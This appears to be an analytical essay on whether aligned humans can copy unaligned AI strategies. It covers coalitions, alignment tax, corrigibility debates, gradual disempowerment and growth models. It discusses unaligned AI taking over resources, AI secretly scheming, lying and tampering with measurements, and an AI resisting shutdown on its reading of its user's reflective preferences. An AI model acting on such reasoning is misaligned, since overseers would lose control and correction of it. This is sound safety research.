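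Complete victory takes more effort when the losing side has places to hide. Hirshleifer prefers the difference formula for conflicts with sanctuaries, poor information and tired victors, because it leaves the losing side with something. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, and the second gives up without a fight but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Finding and taking the rest would require more effort than it is worth to the winner. Such a small remainder hardly matters for ordinary spoils, but a hidden copy of an AI system might start growing again.

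The rival AI must also be unable to do unacceptable damage before it loses. All these conditions are easiest to meet early, while the AI still depends on electricity, chips and customers that others control.

### Holding the bloc together

So far, we have assumed that the bloc acts like a single person. Christiano's ninth way for the strategy-stealing assumption to fail is that unaligned AIs may unite more easily than people can. Finnveden's *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* describes this as "easier to coordinate around simpler goals". Two AIs with explicit goals, say one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, could agree to build a successor that values both in fixed proportions. People who don't yet know what they want in the long run can't specify a shared goal this way.

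The majority could lose much of the prize if it is much less united than its rivals. Suppose ten unaligned AIs each hold 1% of the world's resources, people hold the other 90%, and $a=2$. If the AIs merge while people stay in 90 equal groups, the AIs get 53% of the prize. People can prevent this without uniting completely, by forming blocs as large as the merged AI. With nine such blocs, the AI's share falls to 10%.

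A bloc can also do better than separate groups despite some internal friction. With $a=2$, a single bloc of 99 units could waste almost nine tenths of its resources on disputes and administration and still limit a rival with one unit to 1%, the same share the rival would get against separate groups. With $a=1.2$, the bloc could waste only a little over half.

Christiano suggests some cruder arrangements for people who can't specify their goals or don't know what they will eventually want: lotteries, equal division of the proceeds, and votes that can overrule decisions.

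A lottery could quickly and fairly decide which of several groups controls a joint project, but it would be a poor way to settle the whole future. If 99 groups drew lots for everything, each would have about a 1% chance of winning, and the 98 losers would have a strong reason to ignore the result. Lotteries seem better suited to repeated, limited choices, such as whose experiment runs first.

Equal division works better for people who are unsure of their goals, since each gets flexible influence to use later. But it weakens the incentive to contribute, because a group that makes an extra effort supplies all of it and receives only a ninety-ninth of the gain. Jia and colleagues report laboratory contests by Ahn and others in which people made less effort as members of a group than when playing alone. A bloc could avoid some of this by rewarding members according to what they contribute, if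 it can measure that.

Votes let members correct a joint project that goes wrong, including one whose AI systems have started to pursue other goals, but voting takes time. If a bare majority can overrule anything, it can also take the other members' share, while requiring nearly everyone to agree lets a small group block action in an emergency.

How closely the members have to coordinate also depends on the task. Buck and colleagues worked out several games in which two of three players form a coalition against the third. Full communication lets the two coordinate their moves as they make them. With partial communication, they can agree beforehand on a plan and on their probabilities but must choose independently. The table gives the lone player's average loss per round when the coalition plays as well as it can.

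| Game | Partial communication | Full communication |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices, odd player pays the others | 0 | 1 |
| Two choices, odd player collects from the others | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper or scissors, odd player collects from the others | 1/2 | 2/3 |

When the odd player pays, the partners need to make the same choice without the third player guessing it, so they have to toss a shared coin in secret. A prior agreement does not help here. The same is true in the three-player Guts poker that Buck and colleagues analyse.

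In the game where the odd player collects, the partners agree that one will always play "one" and the other will always play "two". The third player then matches one of them and pays the other. Announcing the plan would not hurt them. In rock-paper-scissors, one partner always plays rock, and the other tosses a private coin to choose between paper and scissors. This earns them three quarters of what they would get with full communication.

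These are tiny games with two players against one, so the numbers don't carry over to a contest with an AI. But they do show that a large bloc can benefit from coordination without keeping a shared secret, as long as its plan mainly assigns different roles to different members. For example, it could divide the world's data centres among inspection teams. A surprise raid on every data centre at once would need secrecy, which a bloc with many members would find hard to keep.

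### When a bloc can exclude its own members

A bloc strong enough to exclude a rival may also be able to exclude some of its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. If larger trading blocs grow faster, as he argues they might, 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2. People who foresaw this might prefer that no faction outgrow the rest.

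Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not hold a bloc back. One is that people take risks. Groups stage coups even though a successful coup sets a precedent for the next one. The gamble is also favorable on average, because the 51 divide the whole economy among themselves. Each can expect about 2% of it, whatever happens later, instead of the 1% they started with. But if the splitting continues until only two members remain, that average consists of a 4% chance of owning half the economy and a 96% chance of irrelevance. Many people would rather keep a safe 1%. The members' willingness to gamble may explain why a bloc forms, but it doesn't protect those who lose out later.

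Ideology is one of the two replies that Davidson finds especially compelling. A bloc united by a belief in democracy, for instance, may reasonably expect that no part of it will later unite around something equally motivating. The argument seems stronger for a bloc that forms against an AI hostile to everybody, since excluding that AI sets no obvious precedent for excluding people. But the bloc's members may disagree about which systems are hostile. Two countries could each call the other's military AI unaligned, and each would be right about the effect on its own citizens. A bloc can also split once its shared enemy is gone, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945.

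The members could instead use AI to make credible commitments never to splinter. They might jointly build a system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, and give it enough power to do so. This would solve the problem if it worked, but for now it is speculative. A bloc that formed because people couldn't trust some AI systems would depend completely on one, and every member would have to verify that it has no hidden loyalty to another member and no goals of its own.

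Davidson's other favourite reply is that if the bloc is a single country, its government can use its power to stop 51% of the economy from breaking away from the other 49%. States do this routinely, so the reply is convincing within one country. It doesn't help an alliance of countries, which has no government above it. It also doesn't protect citizens from the government itself. Davidson considers a case where a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run both the state and the economy. A bloc could reduce that danger by pooling only what it needs to find and stop hostile systems, and leaving the rest of its members' chips, factories and weapons under separate control. Whoever captured the joint body would then have less to use against the others, but the body would also be weaker against an unaligned AI.

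## Whether aligned actors can copy an unaligned AI's strategy

Dividing into 99 groups protects the majority only if each group can copy what the unaligned AI does. Copying is easiest when the AI's plan is to make money. If the AI buys electricity at night, stores it in batteries and sells it in the evening, an aligned AI with the same batteries can make the same trades for its users.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses a hedge fund to show how copying can fail. A manager with a million dollars mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor. She could split the other $900,000 into nine funds of the competitor's size and have each invest as the competitor does. But she may be unable to copy the competitor because it keeps its methods secret, or because she knows it trains a machine-learning model on past prices but has no engineers who could build one.

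Detailed knowledge and skill can each make up for a lack of the other. If the manager had the competitor's code and data, she could run the model without engineers of that quality. If her team were good enough, she would only need to tell them to make as much money as possible. This is why Christiano's aligned AI doesn't have to watch the unaligned one, provided people can build AI that plans as well as unaligned AI and still works for them.

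### What alignment costs

The strategy-stealing assumption could fail if people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, which Christiano considers the most important way for it to fail. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips. The majority, who want other things, would gain nothing by copying that strategy, even if they knew exactly how to do it.

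In a milder version, developers can align a capable AI, but the result is slower, more expensive or less capable than an unaligned one. Researchers call this difference an alignment tax. For example, a developer might spend an extra month on tests, or a trading system might miss some opportunities while waiting for a person to approve large purchases.

A very large majority can keep most of the prize despite a fairly high alignment tax. In the simplest contest function, shares are proportional to effective resources. If alignment makes each of the 99 groups 10% less effective, the rival's share rises from 1% to 1.1%. If it makes them half as effective, the rival gets 2%. The rival gets half of the prize only if the groups are about a hundredth as effective as it is. The tax is more dangerous if it slows the groups' growth, or if the first to finish takes everything.

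Evan Hubinger proposed a way to tell whether a training method favours some goals over others, in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. He starts from a measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Let $p$ be a probability distribution over possible actions and let $U$ score each action by how well it serves some goal. The optimisation power in an action $a^*$ is

$$\mathrm{opt}_{p,U}(a^*)=-\log_2 \Pr_{a\sim p}\big[U(a)\ge U(a^*)\big].$$

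If 1 in 1,024 random actions would do at least as well as $a^*$, then $a^*$ has 10 bits of optimisation power. Each further bit halves the fraction of actions that do at least as well.

To measure a whole AI system, Hubinger compares it to a quantilizer, an imaginary system that picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of actions. He looks for the fraction $q^*$ at which the quantilizer serves the goal as well as the real system does, and the system's power is $-\log_2 q^*$. (He defines $q^*$ as the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer is at least as good. Since a choosier quantilizer would normally do better still, he must mean the largest.)

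Now let $\mathrm{train}(U)$ be the system that a training method produces for goal $U$, and let $Y$ be the set of goals that people might want AI to pursue. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if

$$\mathrm{stdev}\{\mathrm{opt}_U(\mathrm{train}(U)) : U\in Y\}$$

is small, which means that the method produces about equally powerful systems for every goal in the set. Because the measure ranks actions instead of adding up results, it can compare an easy goal with a hard one. A system that makes paperclips and a system that prevents wars can both have 20 bits, even if the first succeeds completely and the second only makes wars slightly rarer.

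A method with a low standard deviation may still be equally bad at every goal, or fail at a single important one. If it reaches 20 bits for 99 goals and 10 bits for the remaining one, the standard deviation is only about one bit. If people care most about that remaining goal, their system picks from the best thousandth of actions, while rivals with other goals pick from the best millionth.

The choice of $p$ also matters. Hubinger suggests a distribution that gives simple policies more weight, so that goals that require complicated policies take more bits. A commenter pointed out that an algorithm with its goal written into the code would then get extra bits just for having a long goal, and recommended correcting for the goal's length. Hubinger agreed. The definition is therefore not yet a test that anyone could run on a real system, but it clarifies what such a test should compare.

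No such test has measured the tax for systems that could compete for the long-run future, so the available figures are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks a developer who spends an extra month on alignment might have a 50% chance of solving it or of getting AI systems that actively help keep people in power. Another participant in the same debate gave about a 20% chance that AI systems able to replace people would secretly pursue their own goals, and perhaps a further 10% chance that they wouldn't scheme in this way but would still lie blatantly and tamper with measurements, despite some effort to stop them. If these guesses are roughly right, the risk that the work fails is a bigger part of the tax than the month it takes.

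### Plans that the user cannot understand

An aligned AI could also fall behind because it defers to its user. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that this conflicts with long-term success. People make mistakes, and an AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that works out their real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. For example, a user may fail to see the point of a complex plan, and an AI that carries out only plans its user understands can't use the ones that make an unaligned AI formidable.

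Christiano answered that he had broader wishes in mind than Dai supposed. The user would tell the AI to make money and make sure she stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Better still, she would tell it to acquire flexible influence.

Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writings describe AI systems that follow much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that an AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

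Christiano replied that the narrow systems were only a step in training. The system people deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, and its judgements about which resources are valuable would include everything unaligned AIs know on the subject. He also said that the AI should follow the user's preferences on reflection, which are roughly what she would want after thinking it through, rather than what she would say if asked today. He argued that corrigibility wouldn't make sense otherwise, because a user often can't tell whether she is in control of a situation, so an AI can't keep her in control just by going along with her present opinion about it.

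This cleared up only some of the confusion. Issa Rice, another commenter, listed six ways a preference could be short or long, including how far ahead it looks, how much reflection it involves and whether the user has to understand the reasons for an action. Abram Demski worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets, since people like the taste and avoid sweets only because of later effects. Christiano explained that he meant preferences about the near future that take later consequences into account, so someone who avoids sweets for her health has a short-term preference against them.

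Dai's distinction between understanding a plan and evaluating it seems more useful for the question of copying. A director can approve a new engine without understanding the physics, because three independent teams have tested it. Similarly, a user could have other AI systems look for flaws in a plan and accept their verdict. An AI that has to pass only this kind of evaluation can use plans too complicated for any person to understand. But the user then depends on the evaluators, which need to be about as capable as the planner and must not share its faults.

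An AI that follows its user's reflective preferences might also have a reason to resist being shut down, because it could conclude, correctly or incorrectly, that she would want it to keep running if she thought about it for longer. Dai noted that such an AI wouldn't be corrigible in the original sense of the term. Christiano accepted that it might be wise to always enforce corrigibility, even when reflection would favour something else. This would make the system safer against errors but bring back some of the competitive disadvantage that worried Dai.

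At the end of the exchange, Dai asked what happens if the user doesn't realise that a resource is valuable, such as a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano said that the user only needs to accept the general argument. If she expects the resources other parties are gathering to be more useful than her own, her AI would serve her better by gathering those. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent is taking the better squares, but he could only respond by handing over every move to an AI that plays only to win.

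Dai had asked for an exact description of a human and an AI copying a superhuman strategy while the human can still correct the AI. Christiano said he probably wouldn't have time to continue, so nobody provided one. They also didn't settle how an AI would learn the right way to extend a person's thinking. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and that this was the most likely point of failure.

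The example of a chess player who lets an AI choose his moves may overstate the problem, because the player can still collect the winnings and refuse to play another game. But a chess player finds out within hours whether the AI has won, while someone who asks an AI to gather influence for a century may not find out that it has failed until it is too late to take the influence back.

Dai also described a trick that would work against an AI that adopts its competitors' beliefs, which is what Taylor had suggested in the solar panel example. Suppose a rival finds a claim that the AI can't check with its user and that, if true, means the rival would win a future war. The rival acts as if it believes the claim, waits for the AI to adopt the belief too, and then offers peace on terms that heavily favour itself. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example but thought his aligned AI would be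 safe, since it doesn't literally copy. If it doesn't copy, though, it needs its own well-founded beliefs, which Taylor's method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Advantages that come from the values themselves

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two things that are often called the alignment tax. The first is the resources it takes to get an AI to pursue the values you choose, and the second is the disadvantage of those values once the AI has them. For instance, if you forbid your AI to lie, training it not to lie may be expensive, and the honest AI may also lose customers to a competitor that lies. Better alignment techniques can reduce only the first.

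Carlsmith illustrates the role of values with a security guard whom parents hire to protect their children. The parents' values direct the guard's work, but neither the parents nor the children have to be good at fighting. Similarly, people could be hopeless at every job in a future economy and still get what they want if AI systems work on their behalf. Copying an unaligned AI's strategy fails only if the values put the worker at a disadvantage, as they would if the parents insisted that the guard never touch an intruder.

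He also distinguishes such disadvantages from competition that makes everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to sign a treaty if they can trust each other to keep it. A party with an advantage that others can't copy has no such reason to give it up.

#### Moral limits on means

An unaligned AI can use any method that works, while most people would rule out some methods even if they were effective. Dai's example is an AI that gathers resources by running huge numbers of computer programs that suffer. He suggested that an AI might choose such a method to prevent decent people from copying its plan. Christiano wasn't sure that was possible. The suffering would presumably have to contribute to the plan, since otherwise the majority could copy the plan without it.

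The guarantee in Taylor's theorem does not cover a majority that refuses some of the available actions. How much of the future that majority loses depends on how much more effective the refused actions are. If shares are again proportional to effective resources, an AI with 1% of the resources that becomes ten times as effective by using them gets about 9% of the future.

The majority can also forbid the method it refuses to use. People who won't commit fraud can still outlaw it and seize the proceeds, and a coalition with 99% of the resources is in a good position to enforce such laws. Moral limits therefore put the majority at the greatest disadvantage where it can't see what its rival is doing or can't reach that rival.

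#### Goals that are easy to measure

Hubinger thinks current training methods work much better for goals that are easy to measure. He imagines an AI aligned with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, meaning that it tries to do whatever Pichai asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is far better at making money than at improving the world, Pichai may give it more and more power to make money without noticing that his other values are being neglected. Even if he notices, competitors with similar systems may force him to continue.

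In this example, one man's measurable goal takes priority over his other goals, even though there is no unaligned AI. This is also a reason to doubt that money earned by an aligned AI is always flexible influence. Pichai could in principle spend the profits on anything he likes, but his AI may be bad at turning them into the things he cares about most.

#### Institutions that pursue simple targets

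Organisations can have the same bias. Christiano worries that large groups of people may work much better when they pursue something like a short-term metric, such as quarterly sales. A society of such groups would slowly come to serve those metrics. He expects the danger to come from generalised versions of them, because an organisation that cares only about the next quarter tends to damage itself eventually, which corrects the problem.

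He thought in 2019 that institutions were weaker than people and would probably remain so over the medium term. A company with 10,000 employees may be far smarter than any one of them, but most of what it gains goes to wages and dividends, which people spend as they like. Bureaucracies can come to act in ways that nobody wants, but he considered them bad at acquiring resources and defending themselves.

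This is reassuring only as long as companies need employees. An AI system can replace them, and people would then no longer share in a company's gains through wages. Shareholders would still receive dividends, so whether people share in the gains would depend on whether shareholders can keep their rights.

#### Persuasion

If an AI tries to do whatever a particular person wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what that person wants. A paperclip maximiser lacks this weakness. Christiano lists it as a kind of fragility, like the risk that somebody kills the person. The person could protect herself by talking to nobody, but most people want to stay in touch with each other, and she would also learn less about what she should want.

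Finnveden adds that it helps to have values that are easy to argue for, as long as human opinion matters strategically. Suppose a company wants a city's voters to approve a data centre, a charity wants them to reject it, and both have equally capable AI systems. The charity's AI can use the same rhetorical techniques as the company's, but those techniques will win more votes for the company if "lower electricity bills" is a more persuasive message than "some risk to the water supply in thirty years". A majority could limit this advantage by making sure that people have advisers they can trust, though somebody who has been persuaded to distrust an adviser won't listen to it.

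#### Values that change between generations

Christiano calls value drift the most obvious and important way copying has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future could not reliably carry them out, because his great-grandchildren would want something else. But if he thought that later generations would be wiser and should get what they want, he only needed to wait and help prevent rash decisions that would affect all of civilisation. An AI that can store its goal in a file and copy it exactly can avoid value drift.

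Christiano isn't very worried about this, partly because he thinks each generation should give the next the freedom it received. He estimates that this kind of drift concerns him about a tenth as much as other kinds. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand power to a new generation. He worries more about unusual changes, such as genetic engineering that substantially alters what people want.

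Drift in values counts as a loss only if "people" means the people of today and what they value. Their share could shrink this way even without any unaligned AI. If "people" instead means whoever is alive at the time, they can keep 99% of the influence however much their tastes change. People who care less about the distant future than an AI does are also at a disadvantage, because they will save less for it.

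### Groups A and B

The disagreement about these advantages is sharpest in the debate on gradual disempowerment. This is the idea that people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without any AI system revolting. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this is likely even if developers solve alignment, because people would voluntarily give AI more and more power, but Greenblatt doubts it.

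One of his critics proposed a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's members tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's members tell theirs to do the same, but only if the human members are sure to stay in charge. The critic predicts that Team A will survive but its human members will no longer be in power.

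Greenblatt disputed the rule that only one team survives. He preferred to ask how much power B would lose relative to A and whether the loss would continue. He also changed the request so that B's members ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible on average, without demanding certainty.

With those changes, he thinks B loses almost nothing if alignment is solved. B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep B's members alive, and let them decide how to use the resources in the long run. If the contest has a single winner after all, B's chance of winning is still nearly 50%.

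For the case where alignment isn't solved, Greenblatt has B start at a random point between three months behind A and three months ahead. B spends one month on alignment, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 33%. The alignment work succeeds half of the time, so B's chance of winning with an aligned AI is about 17%, a third of its original chance of winning.

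The example has only one team on each side, so it doesn't show what happens to a large majority. Suppose there are 100 equal teams, each would finish at a random time within the same six months, and the first to finish takes everything. If 99 of them spend an extra month on alignment, the remaining team has a one-in-six chance of finishing in the first month, before any of the others can. If it finishes later, the race is close to even among the 100 teams, which adds about 1% to its chance of winning. So a team with 1% of the resources has about an 18% chance of taking everything. Splitting the majority into 99 teams hardly helps, because the extra month delays them all.

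The month matters much less if several teams can survive, as Greenblatt expects. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there will be a single winner rather than how good aligned AI can be. Greenblatt named another crux, which is whether the alignment tax recurs. He thinks it applies only once, after which well-aligned systems can align their successors, while his critic expects it to continue.

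The critic argues that safety and speed will keep competing even when each AI sincerely tries to help. For example, an AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned but will let them win if it is. The owners may well accept. If they accept five such offers in a row, the chance that the last system is aligned is 59%, and after ten it is 35%. The critic also expects that getting strong evidence of alignment will continue to take a lot of resources, so people who don't gather it will have an advantage even when their systems turn out to be aligned.

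Another critic compared two companies with the same monthly budget of $10,000. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the other employs ten AI workers. The critic predicted that investors will prefer the second company and the first will go bankrupt. Greenblatt replied that people might all lose their jobs, but that this doesn't determine who owns the companies. Some people could keep control and cheaply support everyone else. This is Carlsmith's distinction between workers and the values they serve, and it seems right. But most people would then depend on a few owners, which Greenblatt doesn't think they should find reassuring.

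The critics' remaining argument is that those owners, like other people nominally in charge of large institutions, often serve their institutions more than they direct them. British officials, for example, act in the King's name without taking his orders. An AI that works for an institution might similarly leave its human head with a title but little power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions why this would happen to everyone. It argues that only a few countries and companies are likely to dominate, and that the dozens of people who control them would have truthful, extremely capable assistants to warn them if their actions were leading to disaster. David Duvenaud, who helped develop the case for gradual disempowerment, partly agrees. He concedes that AI systems aligned to one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them.

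An AI assistant's warnings help only people who are willing to listen, though. One participant in the debate recalled that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, but he introduced the controls anyway. An AI adviser might not have changed his mind. So capable assistants make it much less likely that every powerful person loses control by accident, but some could still give their resources away.

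The 99% claim also depends on how many people have an AI aligned to them. If three companies decide the goals of every system, the majority can't really form 99 groups. As a remedy, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes requiring developers to give outside firms deep access to their models. Competing firms could then align the same models to different users, and the developers wouldn't have to publish them. This would make it cheaper for smaller groups to get an AI that represents them, but each additional firm might misuse its access.

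### How to tell whether copying is failing

If copying works, an unaligned AI should do about as well as an average aligned group that started with the same resources. Among 100 such parties, it should come first in about one contest in a hundred. One good year would prove little, but the same system would come first three years in a row by luck only once in a million tries, if the years are independent. The observer has to choose the system in advance, because some party will always come first. Nobody can make this comparison for a system that hasn't been recognised as unaligned.

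If aligned groups catch up soon after a rival's method becomes public, they had only lacked information. But if they know the method and still fall behind, something about their systems or values is stopping them from using it, as when a company loses contracts because it refuses to bribe officials.

Measuring how much alignment work delays each new generation of AI would help settle the dispute between Greenblatt and his critic. If Greenblatt is right, the delay should shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. If each generation instead needs another month, or a longer delay than the last, careful developers will fall further behind each time.

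It would be harder to notice measurable goals crowding out other goals, because profits and output would rise even as people found their AI systems little help with anything that can't be measured. The most direct check is whether owners can still redirect what they own. For example, shareholders could order a profitable AI-run company to spend a tenth of its income on something that earns nothing, such as a park, and see whether the money arrives and the park gets built.

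## Keeping a majority while economies and AI capabilities grow

Copying a rival's plans preserves a majority's share only if both sides then grow at the same rate. Suppose each side doubles in a fixed time, $d_u$ for the unaligned AI and $d_m$ for the majority. After $t$ years, the AI's size relative to the majority's is

$$r(t)=r(0)\cdot 2^{\,t/d_u-t/d_m},$$

and its share of the total is $r/(1+r)$. An AI with 1% of the world's resources starts at $r(0)=1/99$. If it doubles every nine months while the majority doubles every twelve, it gains a third of a doubling each year. It has 9% of the total after ten years, half after about twenty and 91% after thirty. A rival that starts with 30% reaches half in under four years.

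The shares depend only on the difference between the growth rates, but that difference takes time to have an effect. By the time the AI in this example reaches a half share, the majority's economy has grown about a million-fold. If physical limits stop all growth once the majority has grown a thousand-fold, the AI ends up with about 9%. So a small growth advantage is dangerous only if there is room for a lot of growth.

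Greenblatt and his critic disagree about whether alignment slows developers once or repeatedly. Suppose both sides' resources double every year. If alignment work delays the majority by a single month, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 1.06% and stays there. If it delays the majority by a month every year, the AI reaches half after about 80 years. That would take 80 doublings, far more than any economy on Earth could manage, so growth would probably end before the AI caught up. With a delay of several months every year, the AI could catch up before growth ended.

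### Saving and spending

People spend much of what they have on things that do nothing for the distant future, such as holidays and restaurant meals. An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. Suppose people have 99 units of resources and the AI has one. If people invest a tenth of theirs for the long run and the AI invests all of its own, the AI owns about 9% of the total invested (1 of 10.9 units).

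In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. The tenth that people invest can grow as fast as the AI's unit, so the AI's share jumps to 9% but doesn't keep rising. He adds that a majority might take back even this advantage, for example by taxing savers.

Wei Dai thought this reply was "too glib". If people would wish, after careful reflection, they had put much more weight on the long term, then the resources they spend today are a real loss by their own standards. Even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could make them lose much of the universe's potential value. He also wasn't sure the advantage would occur only once.

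Whether people keep their majority depends on how they save. Christiano's picture fits someone who puts a tenth of her wealth into a fund, reinvests all of the fund's income and lives on the rest. Most people instead save part of their income each year. If investments return 10% a year and people reinvest a tenth of that, their wealth grows by 1% a year, while the wealth of an AI that reinvests everything grows by 10%. An AI that starts with 1% of all wealth would then hold 9% after about 27 years and half after about 54, and its share would keep rising.

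A tax could also stop this. In the example, an annual tax of about 8% on the AI's holdings would reduce their growth to 1%. But a tax on all savers would also fall on people saving for the long run on the majority's behalf, so the majority would have to exempt them or invest the proceeds for the same purpose. The majority would also need to find the AI's assets.

### Growth that speeds up with size

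If a large party and a small one grow at the same steady rate, their shares stay the same. In Forethought's paper on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson considers what happens if larger economies grow faster. Once AI and robots can do all the work people do, an economy can spend its output on making more of them, which increases output further. Davidson thinks this feedback could make the growth rate itself rise, though he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

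He uses the equation

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's initial output and $k$ measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. In this equation, the growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite at $t=1/(kY_0)$, which no real economy can do, so the equation can describe only the period before growth runs into physical limits.

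Suppose the world splits into blocs with 51% and 49% of output, which don't trade or share technology. For each bloc, the equation gives $1/Y(t)=1/Y_0-kt$. Both reciprocals fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at $1/49-1/51$. The larger bloc reaches 99% of world output when it produces 99 times as much as the smaller one. By then, the larger bloc's output has grown about 2,400-fold, while the smaller bloc's has grown only 25-fold.

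The next table shows how the shares change over time, with $k$ set so that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after 20 years.

| Growth of the larger bloc so far | Its share of world output | Time left before the 20 years are over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 20 years |
| 10-fold | 58% | 2 years |
| 100-fold | 84% | 73 days |
| 1,000-fold | 98% | 7 days |
| 2,400-fold | 99% | 3 days |

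After 18 of the 20 years, the larger bloc has gained only seven percentage points, so a government that watched only the shares would have little warning. The last rows are unrealistic, because factories can't be built in a few days, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If growth depends on size in this way, most of the divergence comes when growth is fastest.

### Trading as one economy

Under the same equation, a majority with 99% is in a strong position if it acts as one economy. A bloc with 99 units starts out with a growth rate 99 times that of a rival with one unit. By the time the bloc has doubled, the rival has grown by half a percent, so its share has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%.

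The majority loses this advantage if it splits into economies that don't trade with each other, and it can lose much more if each of those economies is smaller than the rival's. The figures below apply Davidson's equation with the same $k$ for every economy.

| How the majority's 99 units are organised | Rival's share when the fastest-growing party has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| One bloc | 0.001% |
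| 10 economies of 9.9 units | 0.001% |
| 99 economies of 1 unit | 1% |
| 110 economies of 0.9 units | 50% |
| 198 economies of 0.5 units | 83% |

Making the groups 10% smaller than the rival turns a safe majority into an even split. Small groups are an advantage when size brings diminishing returns, but a serious mistake here. Even groups of exactly the rival's size are vulnerable. If the rival's $k$ is 10% higher than theirs, its output becomes infinite in the equation when each group's output has grown only 11-fold. To do the same against a single bloc of 99 units, the rival would need a $k$ more than 99 times as high.

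The groups can grow together without a common government or plan. Davidson points out that if two countries trade extensively, the relevant unit is their combined economy. He puts the United States at about 25% of world output. It can't outgrow the other countries alone, because they could form a trading bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it instead. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States and its allies already have that much.

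A single country could also come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 70%. Davidson thinks China could also pass 50% if it leads in AI, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-up.

This suggests keeping the aligned majority as 99 groups that make their own plans but trade freely with each other, which would give it the growth of a large economy and the variety of many strategies. Whether the majority should also trade with the unaligned AI depends on the terms. If everyone gains in proportion to their size, the AI's share stays at 1%. Suppose instead that every deal splits its gains evenly, and that the AI starts with one unit of resources and the majority with 99. A deal that adds one unit to each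 side then doubles the AI's resources but adds only about 1% to the majority's. After ten such deals the AI has about 9% of the total. Its share can never exceed half this way, because the majority starts with more and gains as much from each deal.

### Whether a majority can shut others out

To outgrow a rival, a bloc must keep the rival from sharing in its growth. One objection is that Davidson's equation treats output as a single quantity, while real growth needs many products that no country makes alone. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cutting off trade would be very expensive if the United States had to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could make more chips.

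Davidson replies that ending trade might be worth the lost output. If a country with more than half of world output ended all trade, everyone's output might drop to a third of its previous level, but the country would still have more than half of the total. It could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead. He argues that when economies double every few weeks, dominance is worth a few weeks of slower growth.

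His equation suggests that if output drops to a third, growth slows to a third too, so everything that was going to happen takes three times as long. A three-week wait would become nine weeks, but a 20-year wait would become 60 years. Leaders who had to decide early, when growth was still slow, would probably find this option much less attractive.

An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources is a much easier target than a country with 49%. The majority can make nearly everything the AI makes, while the AI probably can't make its own chips or power stations, so a complete trade ban would hurt the AI far more than the majority. The exception is an AI that controls something nobody else can quickly replace, as ASML does now.

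#### The spread of technology

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that countries that are behind can grow faster than the leader, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew this way in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training methods that American companies had developed. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing time per answer, made similar systems much easier to build.

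A leading country would find it hard to stop this. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and engineers can take apart a robot or a phone to learn how it works. Its companies would also want to sell abroad. Suppose American companies have the best AI, and German companies have the factories and skilled workers. The AI is worth most if it helps those workers build robots in Germany. If several American companies compete for the business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

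Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He calls this the part of the argument he is least sure about. He can imagine such an effort after a coup by a small group, or by an alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China already go some way in this direction. (A bloc that succeeded might later split in the same way.)

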